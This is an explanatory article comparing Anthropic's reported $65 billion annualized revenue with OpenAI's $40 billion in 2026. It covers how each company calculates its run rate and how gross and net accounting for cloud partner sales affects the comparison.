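# Anthropic's $65 Billion Run Rate and OpenAI's Revenue in 2026

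## The two figures and where they came from

Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are American companies that develop large AI models and sell access to them. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the two make up most of the market for the most advanced models.

OpenAI was the larger business for years, but two reports in August 2026 suggested that Anthropic had overtaken it. On August 13 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had passed $40 billion, and on August 17 that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July. At face value, Anthropic's annualized revenue was about 1.6 times OpenAI's, a gap of some $25 billion. The gap is approximate because each figure is a minimum. If OpenAI's revenue was actually $44 billion and Anthropic's was $65.5 billion, both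 reports were accurate and the gap was $21.5 billion.

### What the two companies sell

Both companies charge for their models mainly through subscriptions and usage fees. A subscription has a fixed monthly price per person or office seat. Usage fees depend on how much a customer uses the model, measured in tokens, the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes. A quick question uses few tokens, but a coding agent, a model that works through a long programming job largely by itself, can use an enormous number. A customer's bill can therefore multiply without the customer adding seats.

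Customers can buy access to a model from its developer or through a cloud partner, a company that rents out computing power and also sells the developer's models. The partner keeps a cut of what the customer pays. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude this way, and Microsoft also sells OpenAI's models.

The most formal account of Anthropic's business is its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), submitted to the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26. A company files an S-1 before it sells shares to the public. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, found income from metered usage and subscriptions in the filing, but none from advertising. OpenAI, by contrast, does sell advertising, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026) lists a new ad business among the reasons for the company's growth that summer, alongside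 coding software and subscriptions.

The bigger difference is in who pays. Businesses brought in roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue, according to the analyst Harrison Rolfes in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, and MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* gives a similar share. OpenAI's mix is less certain. *不到一年增长超七倍，Anthropic年化收入突破650亿美元* (吕, 2026), from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, put consumer subscriptions at more than 65% of OpenAI's revenue but gave no source. In the same week, Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* said OpenAI was on track to get over half its revenue from business customers by the end of the year. Both can be true only if OpenAI's mix was shifting quickly toward businesses. In either case, consumers provided a far larger share of revenue at OpenAI than at Anthropic.

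The research firm Emarketer forecasts that 5.4% of US internet users will use Claude in 2026, against 36.6% for ChatGPT, according to MediaPost. Anthropic's reported revenue was higher than OpenAI's despite this smaller audience, which is possible because a business that runs coding agents all day can spend as much as many individual subscribers. By April, more than 1,000 customers were each spending at a rate of over $1 million a year with Anthropic, Rolfes said. Rolfes also described the revenue as "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". A customer who pays by use can spend less next month without cancelling anything, and an annual figure projected from recent sales doesn't account for that.

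### Revenue, booked revenue and run rate

Revenue is what a company earns from customers over a given period, before subtracting costs. Most of the confusion about the August figures comes from the choice of period.

Booked revenue is the revenue a company has recorded for a past period under US generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP). The company records revenue as it delivers the service, so a customer who pays $1,200 in January for a year's subscription adds $100 a month to booked revenue rather than $1,200 at once.

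A run rate is revenue from a short, recent period scaled up to a full year. The press also calls it annualized revenue or ARR. GAAP does not define it, so each company picks its own period and multiplier.

Suppose a new firm sells a translation service. It opens in April and earns $1 million that month, $1.5 million in May and $2 million in June. Its booked revenue for the quarter is $4.5 million, which is also all it has ever earned. Its run rate is $24 million if it multiplies June's revenue by 12, or $18 million if it multiplies the quarter's revenue by 4. All three figures are accurate, but the firm has not received $24 million, and it will earn that much over the next 12 months only if its revenue averages at least $2 million a month.

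A run rate is still useful when a company grows this quickly, because its last full year is badly out of date. Anthropic booked $4.585 billion in 2025, by Rijo's reading of the S-1, and that figure is a poor guide for an investor to July 2026. But a run rate becomes misleading when a writer drops the word "rate". Edwards's Fortune newsletter, *Anthropic’s annual revenue run rate reportedly hits $65 billion* (2026), ran the item under the line "Anthropic books $65 billion in revenues". The yearly and quarterly figures that Rijo takes from the S-1 add up to only about $21.3 billion from Anthropic's first sales in 2023 to the end of June 2026. The same newsletter gave Anthropic's revenues at the end of 2025 as $9 billion, which was also a run rate and about double what the company booked that year.

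### The $65 billion

Bloomberg first published *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026), based on documents that Anthropic was showing to prospective investors. The documents gave preliminary revenue for April to June, but the story still used the May run rate of $47 billion. Bloomberg reported Anthropic's new run rate on Monday, August 17. *Anthropic 7月年化营收据称超650亿美元，较去年年底增超7倍* (杨), a summary of that report for the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, attributes the figure to people familiar with the matter.

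Reuters followed the same day with *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026), which relies on one person. In the Reuters text that the Cyprus Mail carried, this person also says that Anthropic had shared the number with investors as part of ongoing financial updates.

Two news organizations reported the figure, but both reports probably came from a single calculation by Anthropic. The Reuters source is decent evidence that Anthropic told its investors $65 billion, but much weaker evidence that an outsider would have arrived at the same number from the company's accounts.

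Anthropic announced its earlier run rates alongside funding rounds, but it made no announcement for July. The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) quotes one funding announcement that gave a run rate of $14 billion. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic vaults to a $965 billion valuation with new funding* (2026) reported that the company announced a run rate of $47 billion with another round in late May. That round raised $65 billion from investors, which is unrelated to the July run rate of the same amount.

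The Next Web's *Anthropic's revenue run rate tops $65bn, a source says* argued that readers should treat the figure with caution because it was unpublished and came from an unnamed person while the company was preparing to sell shares. That was sensible advice in August, but two things make the figure more believable. It fits the earlier ones, since the run rate had risen from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion early in the new year and $47 billion in May. The S-1 also supported the other number that Bloomberg took from investor documents that month, reporting $11.555 billion for the second quarter where Bloomberg had "more than $11.5 billion." This does not prove the July run rate, but it suggests that Anthropic was not giving investors inflated numbers that summer.

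### The $40 billion

OpenAI's figure has similar origins but is slightly harder to trace. PYMNTS attributes it to an August 13 Bloomberg report, which relied on unnamed people familiar with the company's performance. They said the run rate had roughly doubled since the end of 2025. OpenAI declined to comment.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's cofounder and president, also mentioned sales growth in a message to staff announcing a new hire, but accounts differ on what he wrote. PYMNTS quotes Bloomberg as attributing only one fact to the message, that the run rate rose more than 20% from June to July. A few days later, Axios attributed the $40 billion figure to the message. If Axios is right, the figure is a little more trustworthy, because a named executive gave it to the company's own staff. Otherwise, it comes from anonymous people, and only the growth rate comes from Brockman. The message may well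 have contained both, but PYMNTS stays closer to Bloomberg's wording and is the safer guide.

The Financial Times reported the same level for OpenAI. Its August report, which Willison (2026) excerpted on August 23, cited "people with knowledge of the matter" and said OpenAI's annualized revenue had risen 35% in the quarter to date and was "now over $40bn". It attributed the growth to the July launch of GPT 5.6, a new model, after a slow start to the year. The FT also put Anthropic's run rate at $65 billion for July, so at least three news organizations had reported that figure by late August.

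None of these accounts dates OpenAI's $40 billion more precisely than "now," and one is unclear about whether OpenAI had reached it. The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI Projects $40 Billion in Annualized Revenue as IPO Nears* presents the figure as a forecast in its title but reports in its opening line that the run rate has already passed $40 billion.

### Side by side

Once both numbers were out, most outlets compared them. Axios wrote that Anthropic "has pulled ahead" by the latest reported run rates. Channel Insider's *Anthropic Widens Lead Over OpenAI as Revenue Run Rate Hits $65 Billion* (2026) treated the lead as already established, and The Philadelphia Inquirer had placed Anthropic first in reported revenue in May.

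Bloomberg was more careful. Lipschultz and Metz, still comparing OpenAI's $40 billion with the $47 billion from May, warned that the two figures "may not be calculated the same way", and PYMNTS found a similar warning in Bloomberg's August 13 story. Axios also included the caveat, a few lines below its claim about the lead. You and Bye added the two run rates to get $105 billion, and noted in a footnote that the companies account differently for sales through cloud platforms. Their total therefore combines two somewhat different quantities.

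The wording also changed over time. By September 3, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) described Anthropic's annualized revenue as on course to exceed $65 billion "this year" and OpenAI as "on track" to exceed $40 billion. Both numbers were originally estimates of what the companies were already earning in the summer. A reader who first saw them in September could easily have mistaken them for forecasts of 2026 revenue, which would be a much larger claim.

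The comparison could be misleading for four reasons. First, the companies may use different formulas. The Information, whose reporting Axios relays, found that they annualize recent sales in roughly similar ways, but small differences matter when sales are growing this fast. If sales grow 20% in a month, a run rate based on June is a sixth lower than one based on July. Second, Axios states definitively that Anthropic records the full price a customer pays through a cloud partner, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain sales. Third, Anthropic's figure is for the end of July and OpenAI's is for an unstated date before mid-August, which if anything gave OpenAI a few extra days of growth. Fourth, a run rate can differ greatly from booked revenue. The Next Web multiplied Anthropic's second-quarter revenue by four and got about $46 billion, some $19 billion less than the run rate investors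 heard for a date one month later.

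## How each company calculates its run rate

Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying its usage fees from the last 28 days by 13, multiplying a month's subscription fees by 12, and adding the results. Willison (2026) quoted this formula in May from Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, a financial commentary service, who attributed it to "a person familiar with the matter". *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run* (Ehsan, 2026) gives the same formula from a legal document, the second amendment to Anthropic's S-1, dated November 10. The $65 billion figure dates from between May and November, so Anthropic very probably calculated it the same way.

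### The formula at work

A hypothetical firm collects $30 million in usage fees over 28 days and $10 million a month in subscriptions. The usage part of its run rate is $390 million (30 × 13) and the subscription part is $120 million (10 × 12), for a total of $510 million. If usage fees rise to $36 million over the next 28 days and subscriptions stay the same, the run rate increases to $588 million.

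The likely reason for using 28 days is that they make exactly four weeks, so every window has 20 weekdays and eight weekend days. Thirteen of these windows make 364 days, one short of a year, but the missing day is worth only about $180 million on a run rate of $65 billion. Calendar months are less regular. July 2026 had 23 weekdays, and August had 21. If a firm earned the same amount every weekday and nothing on weekends, multiplying each month's revenue by 12 would make its run rate drop by about 9% from July to August, even though its business hadn't changed. Its July figure would also be about 6% higher than the 28-day method gives. Subscriptions don't have this problem, because a subscriber pays the same price for February as for July.

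Multiplying 28 days of revenue by 13 also multiplies any one-time spending in those days. In late May Willison passed on a story from Axios, in which an unnamed consultant described a client that spent $500 million on Claude in one month because it had set no limits on its employees' use. The story is third-hand and may be exaggerated. But if all the spending fell within one 28-day window and Anthropic counted it all, it added $6.5 billion to the run rate, or about 14% of the $47 billion that Anthropic announced that month. The client presumably set some limits afterwards, in which case the $6.5 billion dropped out of the run rate within four weeks.

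Anthropic uses the same calculation for individual customers and products. In the funding announcement that put its total run rate at $14 billion, Anthropic (2026) counted more than 500 customers spending over $1 million "on an annualized basis", up from a dozen two years earlier. It also reported a run rate of more than $2.5 billion for its coding agent, Claude Code. Under the 28-day formula, a customer who pays only by use enters the million-dollar group by spending about $77,000 in four weeks, so some of those customers may never have spent $1 million in total.

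### What Anthropic tells investors about the figure

According to Ehsan's summary, the amended S-1 warns that the run rate does not replace GAAP revenue and is not a forecast. The formula includes no estimate of how many customers will leave, join or change their usage.

Anthropic also warns that nobody has independently verified the run rate, whereas an outside auditor has to examine the yearly accounts in an S-1. A reader of the filing therefore knows the formula but has to trust Anthropic on the inputs, such as which customers count as paying by use and how the company treats refunds and credits.

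Holidays can also temporarily lower the run rate. If the invented firm's customers halve their use in the last week of December, its usage fees for the window drop from $30 million to $26.25 million, and its run rate falls from $510 million to about $461 million. The same effect probably held down Anthropic's run rate of about $9 billion at the end of 2025, if the company measured it over the four weeks to December 31. Growth since then would therefore look slightly faster than it was. A 28-day window ending on July 31 began on Saturday, July 4, so it missed the Friday when American offices closed for Independence Day, but summer vacations may still have reduced use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, mentions claims that the season reduces consumption in the third quarter, but gives no figures. If those claims are right, the $65 billion run rate slightly understated the size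 of the business.

Another warning is that the run rate can include payments from customers whom Anthropic later finds to have broken its usage policies. If Anthropic bans such a customer, it loses all the future revenue that the formula had projected from the last four weeks. An investor who read the earlier figure cannot tell how much of it came from such accounts, and Ehsan does not report an estimate.

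Finally, Anthropic tells investors to expect run-rate growth to slow, possibly sharply. Companies put warnings like these in an S-1 partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they don't mean the figure is wrong. Still, the news stories that reported the $65 billion figure in August included none of this detail.

### OpenAI's method

OpenAI is still privately held, and there is less evidence about its method. The company declined to comment when Fortune asked how it calculates its run rate, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. Forlini adds that a run rate can be based on a period as short as one day.

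The fullest description of OpenAI's method comes from the Wall Street Journal, as relayed by Futurism in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). According to that description, OpenAI takes the money from active subscriptions in a period such as a month or a quarter, then adds a yearly projection of customer usage based on recent usage. This is close to Anthropic's method, which also has one part for subscriptions and one for usage. Taken literally, the description would mean adding a month or a quarter of subscriptions to a whole year of usage, which makes no sense, so OpenAI must scale the subscriptions up to a year too.

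More importantly, the word "projection" doesn't make clear whether OpenAI multiplies recent usage fees, as Anthropic does, or forecasts usage for the coming year and includes some growth. Assuming 10% monthly growth for the next 12 months gives almost twice as much as multiplying the latest month by 12. If OpenAI includes growth, its $40 billion is too high by Anthropic's standard, and Anthropic's true lead is greater than $25 billion. There is no direct evidence that OpenAI does this, and The Information's finding that the two companies annualize recent sales in roughly similar ways suggests that it doesn't.

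A later report also suggests that OpenAI multiplies one month's revenue by 12. In *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters story published by KSL, a person familiar with the matter says OpenAI gave investors its annualized revenue "for September". If OpenAI had annualized a quarter's revenue, it would more likely have named the quarter. The wording may be the source's or the reporter's rather than OpenAI's, so this is only a clue.

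Advertising does not fit either part of the formula, since an advertiser neither subscribes to ChatGPT nor pays for tokens. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), a company announcement from August 31, put advertising at a run rate of $1 billion less than 200 days after launch. That is about $2.7 million a day, so even if advertising had earned that much from the first day, it would have brought in less than $550 million by then.

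### The Cyber Monday figure

The advertising run rate had tripled by early December, and its rise shows how much a short base period can affect the figure. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said at an industry event that the rate was $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after a spike on Cyber Monday, November 30.

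EconoTimes does not give the base period for OpenAI's run rate, but the arithmetic favors a short one. A run rate of $2 billion is about $5.5 million a day, and $3 billion is about $8.2 million. If OpenAI multiplied one day's sales by 365, Cyber Monday had to be only 50% better than a normal day, which is believable for advertising. If OpenAI multiplied 28 days of sales by 13, it needed an extra $77 million over those 28 days. To supply all of that, Cyber Monday would have had to bring in about 15 times as much as a normal day. OpenAI may also have used a base of several days. The business was growing quickly, so some of the increase may have been unrelated to shopping.

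A run rate taken at a seasonal peak is a poor guide to the year. *ChatGPT Ads Hit A $1 Billion Run Rate*, a report on the August milestone in the advertising trade publication AdExchanger, had already noted that the measure isn't much help for companies with seasonal revenue. EconoTimes also treats it as unproven that the $3 billion pace would last.

This has little effect on the comparison with Anthropic. Advertising was at about $1 billion in August, or at most 2.5% of OpenAI's total. If OpenAI's counting method had doubled the true advertising figure, correcting it would make the $40 billion total fall by $500 million.

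### What the length of the window can change

A growing company's run rate is higher when it is calculated from a shorter recent period, because revenue is highest in the most recent days. The table shows the size of this effect for a hypothetical company with $100 million in revenue in its latest month, assuming steady growth and months of equal length.

| Method | No growth | 10% growth a month | 20% growth a month |
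|---|---|---|---|
| Last day × 365 | $1,200 million | $1,256 million | $1,309 million |
| Last 28 days × 13 | $1,197 million | $1,201 million | $1,205 million |
| Last month × 12 | $1,200 million | $1,200 million | $1,200 million |
| Last quarter × 4 | $1,200 million | $1,094 million | $1,011 million |

A growing company's run rate is lower when based on the latest quarter than on the latest month, because the quarter includes two earlier months with less revenue. If revenue grows 20% a month, a firm that earned $100 million in its latest month earned $83.3 million the month before and $69.4 million the month before that. Multiplying the quarter's total of $252.8 million by four gives $1,011 million, about 16% less than the $1,200 million from multiplying the latest month by 12.

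The 28-day window and the calendar month give almost the same run rate. The shorter window leaves out the two or three weakest days of the month, which raises the result, but its formula also leaves out one day of the year, which nearly cancels the increase. Even at 20% growth, the two results differ by less than half a percent.

Both companies' run rates grew roughly 10% to 20% a month that summer. Anthropic's went from $47 billion in late May to $65 billion at the end of July, or about 18% a month. OpenAI's doubled in about seven months after the end of 2025, or about 10% a month, and rose more than 20% from June to July. A little of that July growth may come from the month's extra day. If OpenAI multiplies a calendar month's revenue by 12, the extra day alone raises the usage part of its run rate by about 3%.

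Anthropic's later figures are a real example of the quarter effect. Ehsan calculates that four times the company's revenue for the September quarter was about $68 billion, while its run rate on September 30 was about $71 billion. The method in the table gives a difference of that size for a firm growing about 5% a month.

### Could the window explain a $25 billion gap?

The assumption most favorable to OpenAI is that its $40 billion was a full quarter's revenue multiplied by four, while Anthropic's $65 billion was 28 days' revenue multiplied by 13. If OpenAI's revenue was growing 10% a month, its run rate by Anthropic's method would then have been about $44 billion. At 20% a month, it would have been about $48 billion, still about $17 billion less than Anthropic's.

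OpenAI's run rate had only doubled since December. For the window to account for the whole gap, its revenue would have had to grow by nearly 80% a month throughout the quarter, to more than five times its starting level.

OpenAI more likely based its figure on a month of revenue. In that case, the two methods give nearly the same result, and any remaining difference probably favored OpenAI, since July was a long month with many weekdays. If OpenAI instead used a single day at the end of a period of 20% growth, its figure by Anthropic's method would have been about $37 billion, widening the gap to $28 billion.

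The choice of time window explains at most about a third of the $25 billion lead, and only if OpenAI used a method for which there is little evidence. The run-rate formula also doesn't determine which payments count as revenue, so any difference in how the companies count cloud partner sales carries over into their run rates.

### Is the revenue recurring?

The abbreviation ARR makes both companies' revenue sound more secure than it is. In the software business it usually stands for annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of subscriptions that customers have already signed up for. Some reporters also use that phrase for AI companies, as Mills (2026) did in *Scoop*, a September story for Axios about OpenAI. Nine days later, in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, Mills (2026) used "annualized revenue" and predicted that stock market investors would prefer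 actual revenue to "financial constructs that are far more appropriate for early-stage startups". Anthropic uses the term "run-rate revenue", which doesn't imply that the money will recur.

Revenue from usage fees can fall faster than revenue from subscriptions, because usage customers can cut back at any time, while subscribers have already paid for the month or year. A 28-day run rate shows the full effect of a cut in usage after four weeks. Suppose one firm gets 80% of its run rate from usage fees and another gets 35%. If all their usage customers cut their spending by 25%, the first firm's run rate falls by 20% and the second's by about 9%.

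Published figures don't give an exact split for either company, but Anthropic is probably closer to the first firm because of its business customers and coding agents. It may be moving further in that direction. In the Morningstar interview, Rolfes expects subscriptions to disappear as customers hand longer tasks to Claude and pay for what those tasks consume. Ehsan sees the growing number of customers as a sign that the revenue can hold up. The number paying Anthropic $100,000 or more grew from over 950 to over 11,900 in a year. With that many large accounts, one customer's budget cut matters little, but a competitor's better model could still affect thousands of them in the same month.

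"Recurring" describes OpenAI's figure better, to the extent that OpenAI still depends on consumers who pay a fixed monthly price. But the word applies only to the subscriptions, and many subscribers can cancel at a month's notice. OpenAI's growth also depends on usage. When its run rate stopped rising in the fall, insiders attributed this to customers not increasing their spending, according to Landymore's account of the Journal's report.

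## Sales through cloud partners: gross and net revenue

Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of certain partner sales. Two companies with identical sales could therefore report different run rates. The difference could be large for Anthropic, because almost half of its revenue comes through partners.

### Principal and agent

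ASC 606, the part of GAAP that covers revenue from customers, determines whether a company records gross or net revenue. A company that controls a product or service just before the customer receives it is the principal and records gross revenue, the full price the customer pays. A company that only arranges for someone else to provide the product or service is an agent and records net revenue, its fee or share of the price.

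Control is usually obvious for physical goods. A shop that has bought a pair of shoes from a factory can sell them, discount them or throw them away, so it controls them. An AI model on a cloud platform is a harder case, because the developer built the model, the cloud company owns the computers, and the customer may deal mostly with the cloud company. ASC 606 lists three signs that a company is the principal:

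- It is mainly responsible for providing the service, including for whether the service is any good.
- It carries inventory risk, meaning that it has paid for the goods, or committed to pay, before it has a buyer.
- It can set the price.

These signs are evidence of control, and a principal doesn't need all three. In one ASC 606 example, a website earns a 10% commission on goods that outside suppliers price and ship, so it is an agent and records $10 on a $100 sale. In another, a company buys airline tickets in advance at a discount, resells them at prices it chooses, and has to pay for any it can't sell. It is a principal and records the full ticket price, even though an airline flies the plane.

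If an AI developer controls the service sold through a cloud partner, the developer is the principal and records the full price as revenue, while the partner records only its cut. If the partner controls the service, the partner records the full price and the developer records only the share the partner passes on.

### A $100 sale under both methods

Suppose a customer pays $100 to use a model through a cloud partner. The partner keeps $20, and the developer spends $50 on the computing power to run the model.

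| | Gross method | Net method |
|---|---|---|
| Customer pays | $100 | $100 |
| Developer's revenue | $100 | $80 |
| Partner's cut, as an expense | $20 | – |
| Computing costs | $50 | $50 |
| Developer's profit | $30 | $30 |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 30% | 37.5% |

The developer makes $30 either way, but the gross method makes its business look bigger and its profit margin thinner than the net method does.

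The choice of method matters most when investors value a company by its revenue, as they often do with young companies that have little or no profit. An investor who pays ten times revenue would value this sale at $1,000 under the gross method and $800 under the net method. Profit is the same under both methods, so the choice would not affect a valuation based only on profit.

The choice between gross and net revenue matters more for a run rate than for a full set of accounts. Accounts that report gross revenue list the partner's cut as an expense, so a careful reader can subtract it. A run rate doesn't include expenses, so someone who hears only "$65 billion" can't make that adjustment.

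The two methods also give different results when customers change how they buy. If a customer who pays the developer $100 directly moves to a cloud partner and keeps spending $100, the developer's gross revenue stays the same, but its net revenue falls to $80.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI record partner sales

Francine McKenna, an accounting professor who writes the newsletter The Dig, used a similar $100 sale to explain the difference to Mills. Anthropic can record the full $100 and list the cloud provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its share of certain partner sales. Both companies comply with GAAP, according to Mills.

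McKenna told Axios that the choice between gross and net revenue depends largely on which company is the principal, meaning the one that controls the relationship with the client and has final responsibility for delivering the product. Anthropic sees itself as the principal in each transaction, while OpenAI considers net revenue more accurate. McKenna did not think either approach was necessarily wrong. She said two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, depending on their contracts with customers and the arguments they make to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

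McKenna's description is a little looser than the rule. Under ASC 606 the company has to control the service itself, and a partner that manages the customer's account and sends the bill can still be an agent. But her point about contracts matters because the two companies may have signed quite different deals. If Microsoft set the prices for OpenAI's models on its own platform and was responsible for providing them, then Microsoft was the principal in those sales and OpenAI was right to record only its share. Anthropic could still be right to record the full price of a sale in which it had those responsibilities itself.

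The word "certain" also leaves open whether OpenAI records sales through all its partners net. The Information, which Axios relies on here, gives Microsoft as an example of a partner whose sales OpenAI records that way. OpenAI stopped receiving a share of Microsoft's sales to cloud customers around April 2026, according to *OpenAI expects a $70bn revenue run rate by year-end, Bloomberg reports* (Dina, 2026).

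### Partner sales in Anthropic's filing

Anthropic confirmed in its S-1 that it uses the gross method for sales through cloud marketplaces, the online stores where cloud companies sell other firms' software (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, First Read*).

Reuters had already obtained a confidential draft in late September. According to *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Reuters report, Anthropic counts the full value of marketplace contracts as revenue and treats the partners' cut as a marketing cost. It does so on the grounds that it is the principal, responsible for both pricing and delivery.

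Amazon's and Google's sales of Claude rose from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 47%, or about $2.16 billion, in 2025. For the first half of 2026, EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) puts the share from cloud marketplaces at 48%. That is about $7.8 billion of the $16.286 billion in revenue that Anthropic recorded in those six months. The 2026 figure may include Microsoft, so it isn't perfectly comparable with the earlier ones, but partners almost certainly still account for about half of Anthropic's revenue.

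The partners' cut is harder to determine. Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid Amazon and Google about $351 million in distribution fees in 2025, or 16 cents for each dollar of sales through their platforms. The fees came to 7.7% of Anthropic's total revenue, since more than half of that revenue didn't come through a partner.

The partners' cut was much larger in 2026. *Anthropic Spends $2.7 Billion On Channel Partners Ahead Of IPO* (Haranas, 2026) quotes the S-1, which attributes higher sales and marketing costs in the first half of the year mainly to "a $2.7 billion increase in fees paid to channel partners", companies that sell a product on its maker's behalf. The $2.7 billion is the increase over the first half of 2025, although the article's title presents it as the total. Anthropic spent only $120 million on all sales, marketing and partnerships in that earlier period, so the fees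 for the first half of 2026 were between $2.7 billion and about $2.8 billion, or roughly 17% of revenue.

This money may not all have gone to cloud companies. Haranas writes mainly about consulting firms that help businesses adopt Claude, and notes that the sales and marketing total excludes what Anthropic spends on cloud providers such as Amazon and Google. The excluded spending is for computing power, which the S-1 lists separately at $8.95 billion for the half-year. Anthropic also pays these providers for selling Claude, and according to 龙, the sales and marketing total includes those payments.

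The 2025 figures suggest that cloud companies receive nearly all the channel fees. Those fees rose by $341 million that year, from at most $43 million in 2024, so the 2025 total was between $341 million and $384 million. Reuters calculated that Amazon and Google alone received $351 million, which would be nearly all of that total. This evidence is weaker if Reuters derived its figure from the same line of the accounts by assuming that Amazon and Google received all the fees.

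If cloud companies also received nearly all the fees in 2026, they kept about 35 cents of each dollar of sales, more than double the 2025 rate. Anthropic may have agreed to new terms with them, or resellers and consultants may have started to receive a substantial share of the money. According to the S-1, sales costs could vary with "changes in the terms of our channel partner distribution arrangements". Which explanation is right matters little for the comparison with OpenAI, because a reseller's cut also comes out of the customer's payment and a net figure would exclude it too. Only fees for something other than a sale, such as training or joint marketing, would not be deducted, so 17% may be slightly too high.

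Anthropic seems to have expected much lower fees. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Set to Pay Cloud Partners $80 Billion Through 2029* (2026) reports The Information's February analysis of the company's forecasts. Anthropic forecast that the cloud providers' cut would be around $360 million for 2025, which was very close to the actual amount, and $1.9 billion for 2026. It paid more than that in the first half of 2026. Much of the difference probably comes from sales growing faster than planned, but estimates of the cut made before the S-1 are still likely to be too low.

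Gross revenue also grows faster than net revenue when the cloud partners' cut rises. Anthropic's gross revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times the $1.163 billion that Rijo gives for the first half of 2025. With channel fees subtracted from both periods, the multiple is about 12 or 13.

### OpenAI's criticism

OpenAI's best-known criticism of this method is an April 2026 staff memo by Denise Dresser, its chief revenue officer. The Verge obtained the memo, according to Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds*. Dresser wrote that Anthropic was overstating its annualized revenue by about $8 billion by counting too much of the revenue it shared with cloud partners, according to Fortune (2026). She objected to Anthropic "grossing up" its agreements with Google and Amazon instead of using net figures, Gizmodo reported.

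Which company was ahead at the time depended on whether the $8 billion was counted. Bloomberg had just reported that Anthropic's run rate was more than $30 billion. Subtracting $8 billion leaves about $22 billion, and Gizmodo pointed out that this put Anthropic behind OpenAI, whose reported run rate was around $24 billion.

Dresser was not a neutral source, since she ran sales at Anthropic's main competitor and was writing to her own staff. In the same memo, she accused Anthropic of building its story on fear and on the belief that "a small group of elites should control AI". As far as anyone knows, she had no access to Anthropic's accounts.

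The S-1 allows a rough check of her number. An $8 billion overstatement is about 27% of a $30 billion run rate. If 48% of sales went through partners, they would have had to keep about 56 cents of every dollar they sold to produce an overstatement that large. The filing suggests they kept at most about 35 cents in the first half of 2026, and Reuters calculated 16 cents for 2025. At 17% of revenue, the figure for the first half of 2026, the overstatement in April would have been about $5 billion.

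That is well short of $8 billion, but it would still have lowered Anthropic's run rate to about $25 billion, roughly level with OpenAI's. Dresser probably exaggerated the effect, but she was right that in April, which company looked bigger could depend on the accounting method.

Dresser also told staff in the memo that OpenAI's new partnership with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, had produced "frankly staggering" demand, according to Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026). She wanted to turn the partnership into a large distribution channel. OpenAI would then have to decide whether it was the principal in sales through Amazon, the same accounting question on which Dresser was criticizing Anthropic. It could reach a different answer than it did for its Microsoft sales if the Amazon contract gave it more control.

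Reuters reported in June that OpenAI had told investors as well as employees that Anthropic's method inflated its revenue by billions of dollars. According to 龙, Anthropic replied that it follows established accounting standards and records gross revenue because it is the principal in these transactions.

### The case for recording the full price

Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* summarizes Anthropic's position that it is the primary provider of the service and the cloud companies are distribution channels. Customers who choose Claude on Amazon's platform want Anthropic's model, much as people who buy a novel online want a particular book and don't care much which website takes the order. The comparison has limits, since an online shop that buys its own stock of the novel is the principal in that sale. Whether Anthropic is the principal therefore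 still depends on the details of who controls the service.

What is public about the S-1 mostly supports Anthropic on those details. The company says it sets the price and is responsible for delivering the service, which are two of the three signs of a principal. It also warns investors that cloud providers can see its prices and commercial terms, and might use this information when deciding how much computing power to give Anthropic or how hard to promote its models. That risk makes more sense if Anthropic sets the prices than if the cloud providers do.

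Anthropic also carries something like inventory risk. At the end of 2025, it had $54.6 billion in non-cancellable commitments for hosting and computing power, according to 龙. It has since agreed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon Web Services from May 2026 through April 2036, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic would owe this money even if customers stopped buying Claude, much like a company that buys airline tickets before it has passengers, although some of the computing power is for training new models rather than serving customers.

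龙 reports that two unnamed customers each provided 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. Amazon and Google together handled 47%, so at least one of them handled more than 23%. If Anthropic had treated the cloud companies as its customers, that larger share would have appeared in its list of large customers. It evidently counts the businesses that use Claude as its customers, as a principal selling through agents should.

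The best evidence on the other side is that the partners collect much of the cash. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and Amazon and Google were responsible for collecting 60% of it, up from 42% a year earlier. Anthropic warns that disputes or delays could hurt its cash flow even where it has a contract directly with the customer. Collecting the money gives a partner some power over Anthropic, but it doesn't necessarily give the partner control of the service. The website in the ASC 606 example also handles customers' payments and is still an agent.

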